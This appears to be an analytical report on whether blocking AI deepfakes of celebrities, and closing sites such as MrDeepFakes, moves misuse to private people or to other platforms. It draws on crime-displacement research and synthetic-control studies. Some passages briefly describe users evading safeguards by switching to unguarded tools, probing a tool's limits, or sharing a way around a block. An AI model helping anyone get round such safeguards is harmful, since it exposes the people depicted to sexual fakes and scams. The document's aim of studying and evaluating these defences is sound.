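| Man humiliating an acquaintance | 0 | 8 | −2 | −7 | 6 | Carries on as before |

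Blocking AI images of celebrities stops a casual fan but leads a scammer to target a private person instead. Both face the same obstacles, but the scammer will accept a substitute for the celebrity and the fan won't. A keen fan, who differs from the casual one only in wanting the picture more, switches to another tool.

Now suppose the unguarded tool takes only 2 points of effort to use instead of 5. The casual fan no longer gives up, because using it to fake the star now scores 2. The scammer goes back to faking famous people, which scores 6 on the unguarded tool, compared with 5 for faking a private person on the popular one. Easy unguarded tools therefore make celebrity safeguards less effective, but they also reduce the danger those safeguards pose to private people, because an offender who can still reach his preferred victim has little reason to pick another.

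If the popular tool also blocked fakes of private people, at the original effort levels, the man who wants to humiliate an acquaintance would move to the unguarded tool, where his score is 1. The scammer would move there too and use a famous face, for a score of 3. If the unguarded tool then took two more points of effort, perhaps because search engines had stopped listing it, the first man would give up and the scammer would continue. For someone with a fixed victim, the effort needed to use the next tool matters more than any list of protected names.

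Some nudifiers charge only a dollar a picture, which makes the premise easy to believe, but small inconveniences other than price can be enough to stop people like the casual fan. A more basic problem is that nobody can observe the values in the table. If a blocked user stops, one can say that the fake was worth little to him, and if he switches, that it was worth a lot, so the model fits whatever happened. To test it, a researcher would have to measure commitment before the block, for instance by counting the fakes each user made, and then see whether the heaviest users were the most likely to switch.

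### The offender knows of the alternative

A blocked user who wants to change tools has to learn that an unguarded one exists. Changing victims requires much less knowledge, because he already knows plenty of private people and only has to discover that the safeguard doesn't cover them. Economists have studied how much this kind of knowledge matters by looking at a car tracker that was hidden from thieves in one country and advertised in another.

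The tracker, Lojack, is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards. After an owner reports a theft, the police or the company activate it remotely and follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, reasoned that visible precautions such as deadbolts may shift crime to people without them, whereas a hidden one may protect those people too. They used data on 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, when Lojack reached some markets but not others, and accounted for differences in policing, local economies and population age.

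*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the main estimate, that every three trackers in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves did not seem to be switching to them. Owners who installed the device, together with their insurers, received less than 10 percent of the total benefit, and most of the rest went to other car owners through the fall in thefts. After Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston and by 35 percent in Newark. Those are before-and-after figures from a time when crime was changing quickly, so the comparison across cities is better evidence.

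Trackers had a large effect even though only about 2 percent of cars had one five years after Lojack entered a market. *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides about the study, shows why professional thieves would care. If 3 percent of cars have a tracker, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 percent chance of taking in at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). With 100 cars, the chance is 95 percent. One tracked car can lead the police to the whole operation, and according to NBER, Lojack helped them break up 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone. Thieves couldn't avoid the tracked cars because they didn't know which ones had trackers.

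In Mexico, thieves did know which cars had Lojack. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install the device, and from 2001 it fitted it free to selected new models in four states, while its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, analysed thefts of insured cars from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends within each state, because thefts might have moved between the four states and the others, which would have made a direct comparison misleading.

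Thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48 percent, from an average of 247 a year to 128. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 52 percent, or about 22 a year, so 18 percent of the thefts prevented in the four states reappeared elsewhere. The increase was greatest in the nearest states, at 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear displacement to other models and suggests that the market for stolen parts explains this, because someone who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another model. These thieves resemble the fan who wants one star, because they looked for the same thing elsewhere when protection blocked their usual source.

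The 18 percent figure is uncertain because it leaves out changes in thefts of other models, which were not statistically significant. Gonzalez-Navarro's central estimate for other models in the unprotected states was an extra 42 thefts a year, with a standard error of 49. Counting those thefts would raise displacement to about 54 percent of the reduction. In the protected states, his central estimate for other models was a fall of 298 thefts, with a standard error of 236. Counting that fall would more than cancel all the displacement. His 2008 draft, which used a different statistical model and somewhat later data, estimated a significant rise in thefts of other models in neighbouring states and concluded that displacement was almost total. The data support a large drop in thefts of the protected cars and some movement to the same models nearby, but how much theft moved to other cars remains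 unclear.

The Mexican data also include a small test of hidden protection. Owners got a year of free tracking and then had to pay about $100 a year to keep it. Only 60 percent did, and thieves could not tell which owners had stopped paying. The tracker reduced thefts by 51 percent in the first year and by 44 percent in the second, even though two-fifths of the cars were no longer tracked. Thieves' uncertainty seems to have protected many of the owners who let the service lapse. Thieves may simply not have known that owners could cancel, but the effect for those owners was the same.

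The contrast between the two countries doesn't isolate the effect of visibility, because they also differed in their police, their thieves and the share of cars with trackers. It does fit what Ayres and Levitt expected, and it suggests a simple remedy for synthetic media. AI companies could keep their lists of protected people secret, so that users would have to treat everyone as possibly protected.

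Secrecy alone probably wouldn't reproduce the American result. A thief can't safely find out in advance whether a car has a tracker, and he may go to jail if it does. Someone using an AI tool can test its limits in seconds. A secret list would resemble the hidden tracker only if the company penalized failed attempts, for example by suspending accounts after a few of them or reporting serious cases to the police. A fixed penalty would deter the casual fan more easily than the scammer, who can open new accounts and treat the lost ones as a business expense.

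### The alternative was not already in full use

Offenders can switch only if they have room to do more of something else. This premise is plausible for offenders limited by time. If a safeguard stops a man who spent his evenings making fakes of an actress, he has those evenings free and many other people he could depict.

Displacement can also occur when offenders were already committing every crime that was profitable. In the theory that Gonzalez-Navarro set out in his 2008 draft, thieves take the easiest cars first, so each further theft is harder than the last, and they stop when the next one isn't worth it. If trackers reduce the supply of stolen parts in one state, the price there rises and buyers turn to neighbouring states, where thefts that were not worth committing before become profitable. Fakes differ somewhat from car parts because people can copy an existing picture of a star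 endlessly, which limits how scarce such pictures can become. A shortage of fakes of singers also would not raise the price of fakes of schoolteachers unless buyers regarded one as a substitute for the other.

The premise is harder to defend for offenders who can produce as much as they like. Suppose a scam gang has enough staff to make 100 calls a day. A call in a celebrity's voice earns $80 on average, and a call in the voice of the victim's relative earns $50, so the gang uses celebrities' voices for all 100. If its voice-cloning service blocks celebrities, the gang switches every call to relatives' voices, and all of the misuse is displaced. Now suppose software makes the calls at almost no cost, so the gang can make as many as it wants. It would already be making both kinds of call, because both are profitable. Blocking celebrities' voices would end those calls without giving the gang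 a reason to make more calls in relatives' voices.

Cheap generation makes it easier to switch victims, which supports the fear of displacement. But it also removes the limits on staff and time that once forced scammers to choose between victims, so private people may already have been targets before celebrities were protected.

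## What crime prevention studies found and how they measured it

Finding out how many blocked offenders switch requires data as well as reasoning about motives and incentives. Criminologists have tried to measure this by counting crimes before and after a prevention measure, both where it applies and where offenders might go instead. Most of this work concerns burglary, street crime, drug dealing and prostitution. It shows how often displacement happens offline, and researchers could adapt its method to synthetic media.

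### Measuring displacement

A basic study compares three areas. The treated area gets the measure, such as extra police patrols. The buffer is where displaced offenders would most likely go, often the surrounding streets. The control area resembles the other two but is unaffected by the measure, so its crime figures show the general trend. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, the "areas" can also be groups of targets, methods or periods of time. In a study of celebrity safeguards, fakes of celebrities would be the treated group and fakes of private people the buffer.

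In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three counts into a single figure, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), while studying 21 burglary prevention schemes in northern England. Ratcliffe and Breen set out the formula in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011):

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated area, the buffer and the control area. The subscript 0 means before the measure, and 1 means during or after it. Dividing by C removes the general trend. The second bracket is negative if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control area, as it should if the measure worked. The first bracket is positive if crime in the buffer rose relative to the control area, which suggests displacement, and negative if it fell, which suggests diffusion of benefits.

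For a measure that worked, the values mean the following:

- **Above 1:** crime fell by more in the buffer than in the treated area.
- **Between 0 and 1:** crime also fell in the buffer, but by less.
- **0:** there was neither displacement nor diffusion.
- **Between −1 and 0:** displacement cancelled part of the reduction.
- **About −1:** displacement cancelled all of it.
- **Below −1:** the measure did more harm than good.

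The quotient is misleading if the crime prevention measure didn't work. If crime rose in both the treated area and the buffer relative to the control area, both brackets are positive, so the quotient is also positive and looks like diffusion. Ratcliffe and Breen therefore also report the two brackets separately. They used the method to evaluate extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, in 2005, and found that crime fell markedly in the patrolled area, with some diffusion of the benefit into the buffer.

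### A worked example

Suppose several AI tools start blocking sexual fakes of celebrities. Researchers count new fakes on a fixed set of websites for six months before the change and six months after. Fakes of celebrities fall from 1,000 to 600, while fakes of private people rise from 500 to 650. The control count, from similar sites in a country where the tools were never available, stays at 2,000.

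The first bracket is 650/2,000 − 500/2,000, or 0.075. The second is 600/2,000 − 1,000/2,000, or −0.2. The quotient is −0.375, which means that about 38 extra fakes of private people appeared for every 100 celebrity fakes prevented. The total number of fakes still fell by 250.

Now suppose the number of fakes on the control sites grew from 2,000 to 2,400. If the other two groups had also grown by 20 percent, there would have been 1,200 fakes of celebrities and 600 of private people. The safeguard therefore prevented 600 celebrity fakes, and only 50 of the extra 150 fakes of private people exceed the expected growth. The quotient is about −0.08. If fakes on the control sites had grown even faster, the same celebrity and private counts would show no displacement, or even diffusion.

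| Control sites, after | Celebrity fakes prevented | Extra fakes of private people | WDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 150 | −0.375 |
| 2,400 | 600 | 50 | −0.08 |
| 2,600 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 900 | −100 | 0.11 |

Researchers without a control would see the same 150 extra fakes in every row and might blame the safeguard for all of them.

In the second row, even the 50 extra fakes could be due to chance. If each fake appeared independently, that estimate would have a standard error of about 41. The real uncertainty would be greater, since one uploader can post dozens of fakes in an evening. The quotient has no built-in margin of error, so researchers have to test the underlying counts separately.

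### Giving some fakes more weight than others

The quotient counts every fake equally, however harmful it is. In the original example, with a steady control, 400 fewer celebrity fakes and 150 more fakes of private people give a net gain of 250. If a fake of a private person does *w* times as much harm as a fake of a celebrity, the net gain becomes 400 − 150*w*. When *w* is above about 2.7, the safeguard does more harm than good, even though the total number of fakes has fallen.

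When the control grows to 2,400, the break-even weight rises to 12 (600 ÷ 50). Someone who thinks a fake of a private person is five times as harmful would reject the safeguard based on the raw counts but approve of it after allowing for general growth. For this person, estimating the trend correctly matters more than choosing between a weight of four and a weight of six.

For ordinary crime, researchers can take weights from estimates of what each offence costs society. Brand and Price produced such estimates for the British Home Office in 2000, covering emotional harm as well as stolen property. A weight for sexual fakes would have to reflect how many people saw a picture, how long it stayed online and whether the viewers knew the person in it. These vary so much between cases that an average weight would be hard to defend. Researchers could instead publish the break-even weight and let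 readers judge whether the true one is likely to be higher. For scams, how much money the deceived people lost would be a better measure than whose face the scammer used.

### What the reviews found

Two early reviews, both summarised in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, gave little support to the idea that preventing crime always displaces it. John Eck examined 33 studies in 1993 and found that 91 percent reported little or no displacement. A year later, Hesseling examined 55 studies and found that 40 percent reported no displacement, though most reported some.

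The broadest review is by Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. It covers situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances in which people commit a crime, for example by fitting locks or cameras. A chatbot's refusal works in much the same way. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion, often of several kinds, which gave 574 separate observations. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26 percent of them and signs of diffusion in 27 percent. The published breakdown by kind covers 572:

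| Kind | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The near tie between displacement and diffusion in the bottom row depends on the spatial studies. Without them, displacement appeared in 84 of the remaining 300 observations (28 percent) and diffusion in 52 (17 percent). Target displacement, the main worry when companies protect celebrities, appeared in a third of the observations where researchers looked for it. That is still a minority, but it is less reassuring than the overall figures.

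These percentages are rough. In an appendix, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies had designs too weak to establish either. Evaluators may also have looked for target displacement mainly where they already suspected it, which would inflate the rate. The 33 percent rate counts a study in which two burglaries moved the same as one in which two hundred did, so it does not mean that a third of the prevented crime moved.

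Only 13 studies had the figures needed to compare displacement with the reduction in the treated area. When crime moved elsewhere in those studies, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the amount prevented, so the measures still helped. This is the review's most useful result, but it concerns places. An equally good estimate for victims would need more studies that compare protected and unprotected people.

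In a 2003 study, Bowers and two colleagues made this kind of comparison in Liverpool, where an anti-burglary scheme had improved security at some homes but not at others nearby. The risk of burglary fell in both groups. But as with the hidden car trackers, this may have depended on burglars not knowing which homes were protected.

Reviews of place-based policing reached similar conclusions. The 2011 review *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* covered 44 studies of extra police attention to particular areas. Sixteen had before-and-after figures for a treated area, a buffer and a control area, so Bowers and colleagues could combine them statistically. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, and increases nearby were not significant. Diffusion of benefits to nearby areas was most likely where crime had fallen in the treated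 area, as expected if the benefits were spreading from there.

Many such studies examined only a few streets, so they might have missed offenders who travelled farther. Telep and colleagues tested this in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas. They combined the results of 20 and found a significant fall in crime in the treated areas, but no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Evaluators of the New Deal for Communities, a British community development programme, found displacement in 2 percent of 383 buffer zones, diffusion in 23 percent and neither in the other 75 percent.

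Finding no significant displacement is weaker evidence than showing that none occurred. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* uses a police experiment in Minneapolis to explain why ordinary evaluations often can't detect displacement. Researchers design these evaluations to measure the effect in the treated area as clearly as possible, which can make them poorly suited to measuring changes elsewhere.

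### Following the offenders

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was the first Weisburd and his colleagues knew of to make displacement a primary outcome. They chose one area with concentrated drug and violent crime and another with concentrated prostitution. While police cracked down on both, the researchers observed the areas and the streets around them and interviewed people involved in the drug and prostitution trades.

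According to Ratcliffe and Breen's summary, disorder declined significantly in both the targeted and the surrounding areas. Prostitution and drug crime showed similar trends, although the drug trend was not statistically significant. The people interviewed tended to resist moving elsewhere, partly because other offenders already controlled the alternative areas. Their accounts help explain why crime did not move to the surrounding areas, which crime counts alone can't do. But the study covered only two areas and looked for displacement only nearby and soon after the police acted.

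Tracking people can also disprove an apparent case of displacement. In Newport News, Virginia, police closed a street-corner marijuana market, and some people claimed it had moved to another drug market. But the other market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers were there. A count of drug offences at the second market would not have shown this. The equivalent for synthetic media would be to check whether the accounts now posting fakes of private people used to post fakes of celebrities.

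Some offenders stop altogether. Researchers studying a street prostitution market in London found little evidence that the women moved elsewhere after street closures and intensive policing. Many had sold sex only because it was an easy way to make money, and they stopped when it became harder and riskier.

### The contrary evidence from Bogotá

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest trial described here, which had less encouraging results. In 2016, Bogotá's new mayor wanted to concentrate police and city services on the streets with the most crime. The researchers persuaded the city to choose the streets at random from a list of 1,919, each running from one intersection to the next. For eight months, police increased their patrol time on 756 of these streets from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The city assigned 201 streets to better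 lighting and clean-up, including 75 that also got the extra patrols.

Because the trial was large, the researchers could look for very small effects on tens of thousands of other streets within 250 metres of the treated ones. They estimated that reported crimes fell by only about 100 in total on the treated streets. On the nearby streets, they estimated an increase of less than 0.02 crimes per street, which added up to 914 crimes. The net effect was an estimated increase of about 813 crimes, or 2 percent of the city's total.

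None of these totals is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 90 percent confidence interval for the net effect runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more. The ratio of the 914 extra crimes to the 100 or so prevented, about nine crimes moved for every one prevented, means very little because both numbers are so uncertain. The estimated effect on nearby streets also changed sign when the researchers counted the patrolled streets within 250 metres instead of recording only whether there was one.

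The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. In the journal version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues conclude that they can rule out a total reduction in crime of more than about 2 percent. The city had adopted the policy because earlier research suggested it would reduce crime both on the patrolled streets and around them.

The results also differed by type of crime. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was significant at the 10 percent level. If these estimates are accurate, the policy did more good than harm as long as the average violent crime prevented was more than 5.6 times as harmful as the average extra property crime. Many people would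 think it was, so the policy could have reduced total harm even though the estimated number of crimes rose.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief kept off one street will look for money on another, whereas a man kept from a drunken fight may no longer want one an hour later. They cite other cases where people had a lasting reason to continue. In India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased.

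The Bogotá results don't refute the earlier reviews. The Bogotá study included streets with only moderate crime, while many American studies concentrated on the worst places. Patrols spent more time on the treated streets but made no more arrests, so the extra time did not take more offenders off the streets. The researchers also measured crime farther from the treated streets than most earlier studies had, and did so while the extra patrols were still under way, so they could have detected shifts in crime that others missed.

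But Blattman and colleagues' criticism of the earlier evidence is serious. The median study of intensive policing had fewer than 30 treated places. Yet in a meta-analysis by Braga and colleagues, eight of 13 estimates of effects on nearby areas had p-values below 0.001, meaning such results would be very unlikely if there were no effect. Blattman and colleagues doubt that such small studies could be so precise, since their own much larger trial never was. If those studies understated their uncertainty, combining them would make diffusion look more firmly established than it is. The evidence still counts strongly against the view that displacement always cancels prevention, but it doesn't settle whether nearby crime usually rises or falls.

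### Does any of this apply online?

The offline results depend partly on distance. Eck found that offenders are least likely to move to places, times, targets or behaviour they don't know, a pattern he called "familiarity decay". A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn its escape routes, whereas a user whose image generator refuses a request can open another site in seconds, wherever its servers are.

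Familiarity may still matter online, where distance doesn't. Moving from a chatbot to a nudifier that also takes an uploaded photograph requires little learning, while installing an open-weight model requires more. A forum in an unfamiliar language or a site that accepts only cryptocurrency may also put people off. Researchers could rank alternatives by how much a user would have to learn, and check whether fewer people move to the ones that require more.

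In Jersey City, the people already working a street could also keep newcomers out. Nudifier customers largely don't face this obstacle, because the sites compete for new customers and one more customer doesn't get in the way of the others. The Jersey City result is therefore a poor guide to what a nudifier's customers would do if the site closed.

Crimes that involve paperwork or payments may be a closer parallel, because offenders can change their methods without moving. The few examples differ. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that it had moved to other likely crimes. But when customs enforcement tightened in the Philippines, importers avoiding duty mostly switched to other methods. Two examples can't establish how often synthetic media misuse would be displaced, but they show that displacement isn't automatic even when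 physical distance hardly matters.

#### Choosing a buffer and a control

Drawing the buffer is harder online. Ratcliffe and Breen advise against an even ring around the treated area, because a river or a busy road may keep offenders from crossing. Online there is no surrounding area to start from, and a blocked user might go to any of hundreds of tools, with new ones still appearing. Researchers could begin with the alternatives that users discuss or that sites link to, but they would have to choose them before seeing where misuse had risen. Otherwise, they could pick the few sites where misuse grew and mistake ordinary growth for displacement.

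The buffer's size also affects whether a study can detect displacement. Suppose a safeguard displaces 150 fakes. If they land on sites that normally carry 500 in total, the increase is easy to see, since chance alone would typically move that count by about 22. If the sites normally carry 50,000, chance would typically move the count by about 224, which could hide the increase. A buffer that covered the whole internet would include almost all the displaced fakes, but the increase would probably be too small to detect.

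A good control is just as hard to find, because displaced users can reach the control sites as easily as the buffer. Suppose that in the worked example there was no general growth, but blocked users posted 100 fakes on the control sites in addition to the 150 extra fakes of private people. The safeguard prevented 400 celebrity fakes and displaced 250, so the true displacement rate was about 63 percent. A researcher who mistook the increase on the control sites for general growth would calculate a quotient of −0.28 and report a rate of 28 percent.

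Blattman and colleagues faced a similar problem in Bogotá, where many of the comparison streets were close to patrolled ones. They compared treated streets with streets more than 250 metres away, and adjusted for the greater chance that random assignment would place a patrol near streets in dense areas. Without those corrections, they would have greatly exaggerated how much crime had moved. Online researchers can't use physical distance in this way, but they might look for sites separated by language or membership, or combine several unaffected sites into an artificial control, as studies of deepfake forums have done.

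#### Copies and late effects

Counting fakes differs from counting burglaries because an uploader can post the same fake on ten websites. Counting every copy would record one displaced fake as ten. Researchers can avoid this by matching identical pictures and counting each once, or by counting the people depicted. Copies still matter when measuring harm, because each one may reach new viewers and give the victim another removal request to file.

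People can also copy tools. Each burglar has to learn how to get past better locks, but one programmer can find a way around a company's block on a type of image and share it with thousands of people who could never have found it themselves. Displaced misuse could then exceed the misuse prevented, giving a quotient below −1. Displacement online could therefore be larger than the small effects found offline.

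Workarounds may take time to spread. Bowers and colleagues studied an English scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses. After a delay, burglars began to use front doors and other entry points more often, but burglary still fell substantially overall. A study that stopped after the first few months would have missed the change of method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that most evaluations follow crime for less than two years after a measure starts. Users can learn of new AI tools in much less time, but a person who starts by using someone else's website may need a year to start running a model at home.

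#### Misuse that moves out of sight

Studies that measure crime only in nearby areas miss crime that moves farther away. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that some crime probably moved to distant streets where the rewards were high and the risk of being caught was low, and that their method would miss it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also accepts that published research may understate displacement, because offenders may move to places the police have no data on or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

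If blocked users moved to private chats or to software on their own computers, public websites would show fewer fakes of celebrities and no rise in anything else, and the safeguard would look more effective than it was. Surveys could find some of the missing cases, but only if the victims know about the fakes. In Bogotá, the researchers surveyed about 24,000 people because residents report most crimes other than homicide less than half the time. They found no sign that extra patrols made people more willing to report crime, so changes in reporting probably did not distort the results.

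Online posts usually carry dates, and a public account may show whom its owner targeted before and after a safeguard was introduced. With enough of these records, researchers could follow individual uploaders, which few crime studies have done with offenders. They would still lose track of anyone who opened a new account or stopped posting in public.

AI companies could provide better evidence by varying protection at random. For example, a voice-cloning service that can't verify every local candidate at once could add them to its blocked list in random order, starting with half the candidates in some races and none in others. It could then compare the unlisted candidates in the half-protected races with the candidates in the unprotected races. If the unlisted candidates suffered more fakes, that would be evidence of displacement. If they suffered fewer, that would be evidence that the protection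 had spread to people who weren't on the list. Comparing listed and unlisted candidates in the same race would not be enough, because someone blocked from cloning one candidate's voice might clone a rival's.

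## Movement between platforms after a site closes

In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes. MrDeepFakes, a website for the same kind of material, opened about a week later. It became the largest site of its kind, and *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) reports that its videos had been watched about 1.5 billion times. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025.

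The dates make it likely that Reddit's ban prompted someone to open the new site. They don't show how many of the forum's members moved there, or how much of the site's later growth came from people who had never used the forum. If Reddit had left the forum open, the forum might have grown as much as the new site did and reached a larger general audience.

MrDeepFakes members also made fakes to order and taught each other how to make them. In 58 posts that included a price, videos averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. The site had 25 guides and tutorial threads containing 1,229 posts. All of this disappeared when the site closed, and counting posts on other sites won't show whether anyone has rebuilt it.

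### Why MrDeepFakes closed

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. A week later, MrDeepFakes posted a notice saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data. Wyoming Public Media (2025) quoted the rest of the notice: "We will not be relaunching. Any website claiming this is fake."

It is unclear why the provider left. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not explain it at the time. The provider may have feared the new law, but there had also been unwelcome publicity. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, notes that the closure followed an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the research group Bellingcat. If the law drove the provider away, the closure was one of the law's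 effects. Otherwise, it was a coincidence that both happened in the same week.

### How the synthetic control method works

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the House vote and the closure as one event and looked for its effects on three other sites. Two are large sites for sexual material, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On the third, the anonymous message board 4chan, they studied a section where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

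To estimate the counterfactual, they compared the deepfake section of each site with its sections for other kinds of pornography, which should share in any general growth of the site. No single section was a perfect match. The synthetic control method combines several into a better one:

1. Count the new posts in every section each week. Here the counts ran for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.
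2. Using only the weeks before the event, give each comparison section a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. A program chooses them so that the weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible.
3. Keep the same weights and calculate the average for the weeks after the event. This is the counterfactual.
4. Subtract it from the deepfake section's real count.

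In symbols, the gap in any week is

Gap = Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each X is the number in a comparison section and each w is that section's weight.

Suppose a deepfake section had 100 posts in one week and 120 in the next. One comparison section had 80 and then 100, and a second had 140 and then 160. The synthetic control is a weighted average of the two comparison sections, and it matches the deepfake section exactly in both weeks if the first gets a weight of two-thirds and the second one-third. If the comparison sections have 110 and 170 posts in a week after the event, the synthetic control is 130. If the deepfake section has 190 posts that week, the gap is 60.

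A gap could also arise by chance, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a placebo test. They treated each comparison section in turn as the affected one and repeated the calculation. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means a section followed its synthetic control closely at first and then departed from it. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank by this ratio, counting from the highest, divided by the number of sections. If the deepfake section ranks first of 27, p is 1/27, or 0.037.

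### What happened on the three sites

Most of the deepfake sections ended up well above their synthetic controls. The gaps below are weekly averages for the 23 weeks after the House vote. A "newly active" contributor is one who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
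| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

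Over the 23 weeks, the gap adds up to about 17,000 posts on Website A and about 76,000 on 4chan. The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests. The placebo test included only ten boards, so the lowest p-value it could have produced was 0.100. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant for that reason, but a board picked at random would have ranked first one time in ten.

Not all posts on the request board ask for fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads and judged that 86.1 percent asked for synthetic intimate imagery. That figure covers the whole study period, so it doesn't show whether the share changed after April. The weekly counts also include replies.

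These results are strong evidence that the new law and the loss of the biggest site did not together make people stop posting. There was no statistically significant fall in posting on any of the three sites, and posting rose in most of the sections.

However, the law had barely begun to operate. Platforms did not have to offer its removal process until May 2026, almost eight months after the counts ended. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the three sites. They measured how people reacted to the prospect of enforcement and to the closure of one site.

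### Growth that may have started earlier

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event mainly moved activity from one platform to another. This is harder to establish than showing that activity did not fall, because it requires evidence that the event caused the extra posts. On Website A, the rise started too early for that. Posting began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was plain by mid-April, before the House vote.

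They tested this by repeating the calculation with the event dated to 16 March, a deadline for websites under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts barely changed, at 762.7 a week, but the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79.1 to 634.9. The synthetic control matched Website A much better when it didn't have to fit the weeks between mid-March and late April, which suggests something had already changed by then.

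Users may have seen the American law coming and moved early. Website A would have been a sensible choice, since it appears to ignore removal requests. The British deadline may also have prompted users to move. But the closure of MrDeepFakes can't explain the start of the rise, because the site was still open in March and its users had no obvious way to know that it would lose a provider in May.

A simpler explanation is that AI-made pornography was already growing faster than other kinds. Generators were getting better and easier to use, which would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in a section for amateur photographs, for example. The figures for Website A fit this explanation well. At least 72 percent of all posts ever made in its deepfake section date from the 48 weeks of the study, compared with about 18 percent for the site as a whole, so the section was either quite new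 or growing unusually quickly.

Growth of this kind can produce a large gap without any event. For example, a deepfake section might gain 31 posts every week while all the comparison sections stay level. The best synthetic control would be a flat line at the section's average for the first 25 weeks. The section would start below that line, cross it and keep rising. Over the next 23 weeks it would be above the line by an average of 744 posts, about the same as the gap on Website A. Website A's section also started below its synthetic control, in November and December 2024, and the 4chan board was below its own before April.

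Steady growth probably doesn't fully explain the rise. In the imagined case of straight-line growth, the ratio used in the placebo test is about 12, whatever the rate of growth. Website A's ratio was higher, at 79.1 for posts and 25.8 for contributors. The law, the closure, a better generator or several of these together may have caused the sharper rise.

The placebo test shows that the deepfake section changed more than other sections did, but either an influx of users from MrDeepFakes or better AI tools could explain that. A better comparison would be AI-made pornography of invented people, which benefits from the same tools but is less threatened by a law about real victims. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who used to make deepfakes of real women might switch to invented ones.

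### Labels, an outage and two events at once

Users of Website B sort material with tags, which allows a partial check on whether deepfake makers moved there. Posts tagged "AI-generated" increased, but that tag covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who don't exist. Posts tagged "Fakes", a tag for images altered to look like someone else, stayed close to their synthetic control. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell below their synthetic control, though not by enough to rule out chance. Posts under "Fakes" and "Celebrities" would probably have increased if deepfake makers had arrived from a site devoted mainly to famous women.

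Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users could have deliberately stopped labelling posts "Fakes" or "Celebrities" while uploading the same things as before. The site had only recently introduced the "AI-generated" tag, so some of the tag's growth may come from people getting used to it. A post can carry several tags, so adding up the three gaps won't give the change in total posts.

The timing on Website B is also mixed. Newly active contributors increased immediately, but "AI-generated" posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply for a month. Users may have needed a few weeks to find the site and settle in. The release of a new tool in June would have produced the same pattern.

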